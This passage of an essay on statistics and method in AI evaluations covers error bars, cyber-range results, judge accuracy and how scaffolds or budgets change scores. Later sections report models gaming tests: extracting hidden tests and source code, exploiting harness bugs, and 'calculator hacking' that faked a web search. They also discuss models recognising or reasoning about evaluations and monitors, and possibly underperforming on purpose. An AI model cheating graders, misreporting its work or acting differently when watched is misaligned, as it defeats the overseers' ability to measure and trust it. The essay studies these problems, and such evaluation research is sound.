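When tasks come in groups of equal size *m*, dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent tasks, where ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. Suppose the 430 tasks consist of ten from each of 43 projects, with a correlation of 0.3. Dividing by 3.7 leaves the equivalent of about 116 independent tasks. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. Repeated trials of a task also form a group, so 40 tasks run five times each don't amount to 200 independent tasks.

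*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the size it should be, a "95%" interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

The right error bar also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). A product team may care mainly about the first. If its suite contains the 60 workflows its customers use, it can treat them as fixed, and enough repeated trials will show whether any of them has got worse. A safety team nearly always wants to make claims about attacks that aren't in its test, so its error bars have to account for the choice of tasks.

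These methods require no specialised knowledge of AI. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing models with paired and grouped data, and acknowledges that every method in it is decades old. Someone who has run A/B tests at a large web company has probably used most of them.

Official guidance is less help with agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agentic evaluations, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, which make up much of a safety evaluator's job. It does note that many of its practices also apply to agents.

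### What a score of zero can rule out

A dangerous-capability evaluation may end with no successes at all. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could still have produced that result. Getting the bound just under 1% takes 299 failures with no successes. For large *n*, the bound after *n* straight failures is approximately 3/*n*.

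A model that succeeds at an attack 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 100 tries is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,840 consecutive failures. At the same thresholds, each attempt the attacker might make requires about 58 failed trials. Few safety teams could run that many trials of an agent that works for hours.

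Evaluators can run fewer trials by stopping once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an add-on for Inspect that stops sampling once an estimate is precise or has stabilized. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. AISI notes that a rare success "can be the whole point of the test", so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The savings are therefore likely to be smallest in tests for rare successes, where safety teams most need them.

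The formula assumes that future attempts resemble the trials, with the same kind of task, tools and budget, so even 5,840 failures would not be evidence about a different set-up. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, argue that a model may score low only because it ran out of budget. A defective task could also cause any number of failures. More trials reduce the statistical uncertainty but do not fix these problems.

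A test of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 shows how narrow the resulting claim can be. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model tried to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Zero out of 41 gives an upper bound of 7% on how often Kimi K3 would run code of its choice when attacking similar V8 flaws in that set-up. The bound doesn't cover other software, and it doesn't show that the model can't write a serious exploit.

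### Ten runs at a simulated network attack

The same institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI built. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. The table adds exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

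| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

These runs can't show that the later checkpoint is better, even though it had six completions and the earlier one had three. If the two were equally good and the nine completions had fallen among the 20 runs by chance, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or four billion tokens per checkpoint at the full budget.

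The later checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier one had never done. Counting steps gives more information than counting completions, because it distinguishes a run that reaches step 30 from one that stops at step 5. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But ten runs of 32 steps don't give 320 independent results, because an agent that gets stuck on one step may never reach the rest.

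Some decisions depend on whether a model can do something at all, rather than on which checkpoint is better. If a company's safety case rests on the claim that its model can't complete a given attack, one genuine completion disproves it, even if the confidence interval around the success rate is wide. The evaluator still has to read the transcript to make sure that the agent didn't succeed through a fault in the test. More runs would then help to estimate how often the model succeeds, but they couldn't restore the claim that it can't complete the attack.

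UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single completion that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, which makes a low success rate less reassuring. At 10% per run, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

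Real attempts might not be independent, though. AISI points out that its range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a real company might fix the vulnerability after a failed attack. The calculation fits an attacker who tries many poorly monitored companies better than one who repeatedly attacks the same company.

By contrast, a product team that saw the same three completions in ten would probably not ship the agent, and it would not need a confidence interval to decide.

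### Correcting for an imperfect grader

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include 10 in which an agent sabotaged its work. An LLM judge catches 90% of the sabotage cases (its recall, also called sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts (its false-alarm rate). It will flag about 9 transcripts with sabotage and 200 without, so about 4% of its roughly 209 flags will be correct.

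The judge isn't especially bad. If 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts contained the failure, which is plausible for a common product fault, the judge would raise 1,960 flags and 92% of them would be real. The same judge, with the same measured accuracy, can therefore give a product team a useful list and a safety team mostly false alarms.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall rate of flags. If *r* is the observed rate, *S* the sensitivity and *F* the false-alarm rate, the true rate π satisfies *r* = π*S* + (1 − π)*F*. Rearranging gives

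$$\pi = \frac{r - F}{S - F}$$

In the sabotage example, *r* is 2.088%, and the formula correctly gives (0.02088 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.1%. For the common product fault, it also correctly gives 20%.

But nobody knows the error rates exactly. If the evaluator believes the false-alarm rate is 1.9% when it is really 2%, the formula gives about 21 cases of sabotage instead of 10. If the evaluator believes it is 2.1%, the formula gives a negative number. In the product example, mistaking a 2% false-alarm rate for 3% changes the answer only from 20% to about 19%.

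Ordinary validation sets are much too small for measuring rare failures. hamel.dev suggests including 30 to 50 passes in the final test of a judge. One false alarm in 50 passes is a rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%. That precision is good enough for a product fault that affects a fifth of sessions, but it makes the correction for the judge's errors nearly worthless when sabotage occurs in one transcript out of 1,000.

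The safety team can read all 209 flagged transcripts and remove the false alarms. The judge's false-alarm rate then affects only how long the reading takes. The team still won't see the true cases that the judge missed.

Those missed cases also weaken any claim based on finding nothing. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 transcripts, and people read every one it flags and confirm no sabotage. If the judge were perfect, the upper bound on the rate of sabotage would be 0.03%. If it is imperfect, the evaluator has to divide that bound by the judge's sensitivity, which gives 0.033% for a judge that catches 90% of cases and 0.1% for one that catches 30%. An evaluator who has no true cases on which to measure sensitivity, as in the sabotage study, can't calculate a bound from the number of transcripts alone.

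## Experiments on how the test set-up changes the score

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and loosened the scaffold. Running more trials would not have corrected the first score. Anthropic reports only the two totals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 53-point gain came from each change. Other experiments keep the model fixed and change fewer things at once.

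### What the agent can remember

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% with the Standard agent harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

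The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published the full set of scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

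Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, costing $17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already found a likely explanation with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting. It also has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with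 Astra are consistent with this result.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. A product team building on Astra would care more about the other score, because its product can use the same features. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would too, because an attacker with access to the model could also use those features.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, is a more extreme example. Its developers claim a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their harness, compared with an official 30.16%. They measured this themselves, and the agent could run commands and search files. ARC Prize treats scores obtained with such tools as the combined performance of the model and the tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter. That is a good reason to separate scores with and without tools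 when comparing models with people. But a real attacker would have a computer, so a dangerous-capability evaluation should usually measure the model and tools together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and agent because the agent can affect the score so much.

Product teams can underestimate a model in the same way. Qodo, a start-up that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because it had tested the model only on single responses. According to Anthropic, the model had improved on longer and more complex tasks, and Qodo could see this more clearly after building tests in which the model worked as an agent.

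### How much computing the agent can use

With earlier models, limiting an agent's tokens, steps or time did little to lower its score. UK AISI explains that many of these models soon drifted off task or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive.

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same simple scaffold. They raised the token budget, turned on compaction and let the model submit up to 999 answers per trial. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those trials it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the budgets that published evaluations typically use.

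| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
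| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens raised the score by a third of a point. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The rules for submitting answers also affected the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. A trial counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if a later one was wrong. This scoring would overstate how well a medical chatbot performs, because a patient given five answers can't tell which to believe. It is much more realistic for hacking, where an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider feedback on correctness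 most realistic where something outside the model, such as running the code, can check the answer.

An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. Dividing the largest budget among ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the average rose by less than three points, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. An evaluator who tries only one way of using the tokens may miss the better one.

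The effect is larger on hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures ability much as METR does, by the length of task a model can complete, but requires an 80% success rate. The strongest models could complete tasks of roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend in task length among models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

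AISI also found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task. Its estimates imply that doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most likely to resemble a serious attack. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

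If a safety team kept the same 2.5-million-token limit every year, its scores would be consistent but would increasingly understate what the models could do. A product team might be right to keep that limit if its customers won't pay for more than 2.5 million tokens per task, because a score at 50 million tokens would measure a service they won't buy.

### Memory limits and crashed containers

Agents that write and run programs also need memory and processing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for the task, while the leaderboard's sandboxes allowed brief overruns.

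Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit. Raising the limit to three times the specified resources reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the score was within the noise because most of the agents in crashed containers would have failed anyway. Between that level and no limit, errors fell by a further 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost four. The extra resources let the agents solve tasks they could not solve before, for instance by installing large packages or running test programs that used a lot of memory.

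In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under the strict memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and avoid the problem, so the memory limit can change which model looks better. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks use less memory.

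Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills it. It suggests setting the two close enough that scores at either level differ by no more than the noise. It also advises doubting leads of less than three points unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0.

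A product team should generally copy the limits of its live system. If the agent will run out of memory when a customer uses it, it should also run out in the test. The team also has to keep those limits the same between runs, or it may credit a new prompt with an improvement that came from a bigger machine. A safety team has less reason to be strict about limits, because an attacker can easily rent a bigger machine. Both teams need someone to notice when containers are failing, which METR's cloud engineer could do without knowing about threat models.

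### Faulty tasks and graders

OpenAI has treated benchmark repair as part of safety since at least 2024, although such repair looks like routine quality work. That year it introduced SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. OpenAI wrote then that its work on severe risks had to include examining evaluations carefully, because it might otherwise underestimate or overestimate a model's performance in important risk categories.

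The cleaning was incomplete. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the agent had no reason to choose. The audited problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones, about 82, make up at least 16% of it. A model that solved every problem correctly would be expected to score no more than about 84%, unless its solutions happened to have the details that the tests required. Some models had seen problems from the benchmark in training, which would raise their scores.

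OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. It warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments companies make that a model is safe enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and that the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading.

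The broken tasks may explain part of the budget experiment's result. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, models solved an average of 67% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in one long attempt and 70% with the budget divided among ten. If correct work fails on about 30% of the tasks, scores should level off near 70% however many tokens the agent gets. So the gain of 0.3 points may reflect flaws in the tests more than the value of extra computing. The match between the scores and this limit could also be a coincidence, since the averages cover six models of different strength and a sample of 100 tasks.

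Faults like these matter less for choosing between models than for judging how capable a model is. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. A product team using the faulty version to pick a model would probably still have picked a good one, but a safety team comparing the score with a danger threshold could have underestimated the model's capability by up to 12 points.

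A fault can also make a model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a data-analysis test run by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, in which a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points. He read the transcripts before telling the research team. The newer model often added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows they return, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared after he fixed the harness. METR's faulty tasks had a similar effect, since they rewarded models that ignored the stated goal.

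Access to answers also inflates scores. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reran SWE-Bench Pro after removing each project's version history and restricting internet access. According to Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Buleandra's case stands out because he looked for a fault in a result he wanted. People tend to check disappointing scores more carefully than pleasing ones, so product engineers are likely to check high scores too little, and safety engineers low ones.

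### How elicitation works, step by step

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose the safety team from the earlier threat model has 20 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a planted flaw, and the agent passes two. The engineers read the other 18 transcripts and find seven refusals, five trials that ran out of tokens, two crashed containers and four serious attempts that went wrong. Only the four serious attempts are good evidence of something the model can't do.

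The engineers begin with the scaffold. A sensible first choice is the one the model's developer uses in its own products, because the developer may have trained the model to work that way. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation. The engineers then add the tools an attacker would have and check that the agent can operate them, because a test isn't a fair measure of hacking ability if the agent keeps getting the format of a command wrong.

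Safety evaluators tune the prompts and tools on separate tasks, which can resemble the 20 test tasks but mustn't include any of them. Otherwise they will mistake luck for improvement. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts, each giving the agent a 40% chance of passing any task. If they run all 20 prompts on the test itself, the highest score will average about 60%. Product teams have the same problem and solve it the same way, but in safety work the exaggerated score could lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily.

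The engineers next raise the token budget, starting with the five trials that ran out. They plot the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used, and compare one long attempt with several shorter ones. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. The budget should also depend on the threat model. The thief in the example might have a few hundred dollars, whereas a foreign intelligence service could afford millions of tokens for each of a thousand attempts.

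The seven refusals need a different remedy. If the developer authorises it, the team can test a version of the model with less safety training, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their own evaluations. Outside evaluators depend on the developer to provide such a version. If they can't get one, they should count refusals separately from failures, because another user might phrase the request in a way the model accepts. If anyone can download the model's weights, an attacker could train the refusals away, so evaluators have good reason to try that too.

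Finally, the team reports what it tried, including the changes that made no difference. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, stating the rules on retries and feedback, and comparing successive models at the same budgets. Readers can then see whether a new model's higher score came from the model or from a larger budget or looser rules. In July 2025, AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments to calibrate its risk assessments.

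### Whether elicitation is a safety skill

Apart from removing refusals, a good product engineer has probably done all of this already. Product agents improve through better prompts, tools and management of long conversations. OpenAI gives essentially the same advice to developers seeking the best performance from its models and to people comparing models, which is to retain reasoning and use compaction. The Strands Agents developers got their ARC-AGI-3 score with software meant for building ordinary products. Someone who has spent two years making a coding agent more reliable may be better at elicitation than a safety researcher who has mostly used a standard scaffold.

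That engineer would have to test for the best results a capable misuser could get, whereas Anthropic tells product teams to test roughly the agent they have in production. An engineer can understand this difference in an afternoon, and the work of writing tools and reading transcripts stays the same.

Knowing when to stop trying new configurations is harder in safety evaluation than in product work. A product engineer can stop once one configuration makes the agent good enough. A safety engineer who reports that a model can't do something is making a claim about configurations nobody has tried. That engineer needs to argue that further effort would have changed little, which has no real equivalent in product work.

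ARC-AGI-3 shows how such an argument can go wrong. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with a different one. As effort rose from medium to the maximum, the Standard harness scores were 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. An evaluator who saw only these shrinking gains could reasonably have concluded that the model was approaching its limit at around 65%. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve in their own results may mean that the scaffold has stopped helping, and they describe their scores as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve.

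No single check can rule this out, but several together make a stronger case. The evaluator can show that the curve flattened under two or three quite different scaffolds, and that the remaining failures were serious attempts rather than refusals or crashes. A second team can try to beat the score without seeing the first team's work. The evaluator can also compare the effort spent on tuning with the effort the attacker in the threat model could make. Forty hours might be plenty to match a novice working alone but far too little to match a government.

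Even a convincing argument can go out of date when a better scaffold appears. The Strands developers later claimed a much higher score for Opus 5 than ARC Prize had published, with no change to the model. A product team can adopt a better scaffold when one appears, but a safety team has to allow for it before release because attackers will be able to use it too.

The incentives also differ. A product engineer who raises the score by another ten points pleases customers and probably management. The same gain on a safety evaluation may delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues were working towards, and nobody may notice if the safety engineer stops a week early. Companies can reduce this pressure by letting outsiders attempt the elicitation, provided the outsiders get the same versions of the model and enough money for tokens.

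## Experiments with models that recognise or exploit the test

A payroll program calculates the same wages in a test as on payday. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests, but only because engineers had written code to make them do so. Language models can respond to a test without anyone programming the response, which causes three separate problems. A model may exploit the grader to pass without doing the work. It may also behave differently because it suspects a test, or deliberately underperform. A model can exploit a grader without suspecting a test, since an agent that finds the answers in a folder may copy them even if it believes a real customer is waiting.

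### Three ways to score the same cheating

METR (2026) couldn't get a reliable score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task a model completes half the time.

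METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the trials that involved cheating.

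| Treatment of trials with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure would suggest that the model can handle 20-hour tasks at least half the time.

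Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to reward only legitimate work, but it understates the ability of a model that took a shortcut when it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming work it didn't do. Excluding the trials left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

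METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and the highest was also far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

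A model's cheating rate also depends on the test. In hacking evaluations described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI suggests that the cheating METR saw may come partly from training that made the model more persistent. This is plausible, and it would worry a product team too, because customers want an agent that keeps trying and still follows their instructions.

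### Exploits in product tests

The same kind of problem arose in ordinary product work when Claude used version history from earlier trials. An agent that looks up an earlier fix raises the pass rate without having improved, and a customer's project won't contain that fix. Anthropic recommends clean environments and graders that an agent can't easily bypass.

Some loopholes help customers, however. In a test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's author had planned. The grader marked this as a failure. A product team might accept the solution, or close the gap if the airline would object. Either way, somebody has to read the transcript, because the grade alone doesn't show whether the agent was resourceful or dishonest.

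When a test's answers have leaked, the best remedy is to remove the leak and rerun the task. Anthropic did this for some of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. An improved check found 11 more cases of a team of agents reaching answers by unintended routes. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight of the 11 answers were still correct. Counting all 11 as failures would therefore have been too harsh, although the overall score would have changed by less than a point either way. Rerunning a web search is easy, but METR would have to repair and repeat tasks that can take an agent many hours.

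Exploits can also reach customers. OpenAI found "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. A product engineer reading traces and a safety engineer looking for deception could both find this in the same transcripts.

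### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers mainly look for evaluation awareness by asking the model whether it is in a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for a signal in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why each method can mislead. Asking shows that a model can recognise a test, but not that it had done so before anyone asked. Its written reasoning shows only the suspicions it expresses. Activations are hard to interpret without cases where researchers already know whether the model recognised the test.

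The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which examined an experimental part of the training of OpenAI's o3. This part used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Over this training, the share of alignment evaluation samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tasks, so the increase didn't come from practice on alignment tests.

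Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) returned to this training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model can do this without concluding that it is being tested, for instance by reasoning about whether a monitor will notice a broken rule. Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. In at least one test, it increased even though the model's reasoning did not get longer, so the increase wasn't just a result of having more text to search.

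A fall in metagaming is harder to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples late in that training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

UK AISI found direct evidence that models can become better at recognising tests while remarking on them less often. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone tracking only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

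This makes other recent declines less reassuring. Forkast reports that Apollo Research saw GPT-5.6 Sol express awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But in its own tests, OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Both results could be right because the measures and tests differ, but together they don't show that Sol is easier to test.

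Activations might eventually reveal what a model doesn't write down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They built a probe, a simple formula for reading activations, from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each model's best layer, the probe scored a benchmark question as more test-like than an ordinary chat message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19.

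The probe may have partly detected the style of benchmark questions rather than the model's recognition of a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a model to print a special symbol whenever it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. They then checked whether three families of methods for reading activations could predict the symbol. None consistently did better than chance.

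The model is an imperfect stand-in, however. It printed the symbol on more than 99% of questions from two well-known multiple-choice benchmarks, but on only 5% of requests from one harmful-behaviour test and 15% of ordinary conversations. It seems to have learned to recognise exams better than safety tests. The detection methods' failure is still informative, because conspicuous exam questions ought to be an easy case.

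Awareness matters most if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues review one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which the effects were small at most. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of trying to suppress the internal signals of awareness in that model. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with misuse, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it isn't expecting a test, or that wondering about a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder about a test when dealing with a real criminal. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reports only modest effects from the model's tendency to think about how its work will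 be graded.

A model's ability to recognise tests also makes low scores on dangerous-capability tests less trustworthy, because the model might deliberately underperform.

### What gives a test away

Even a well-isolated sandbox can contain many clues about who built it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out how and why it had been deployed. Although the sandbox had almost no access to outside networks, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name from a username in the settings, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history from a list of more than a thousand model names.

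The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent kept finding others. They also point out that an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test. A real company's server has old files, half-finished projects and badly named folders, so an evaluator who deletes everything revealing may end up with a server unlike any that employees use.

The agent had been instructed to investigate, so AISI's experiment shows what an agent can discover, not how often agents investigate without being told to. Most tests are much easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`.

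### Safety tests made from customers' conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid many of these clues by building safety tests from material the product team already has, real ChatGPT conversations. They use only conversations from users who allow it, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then check for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and the team runs a separate audit to find new ones. The team uses the misbehaviour rates as forecasts, which it can compare with real traffic after release.

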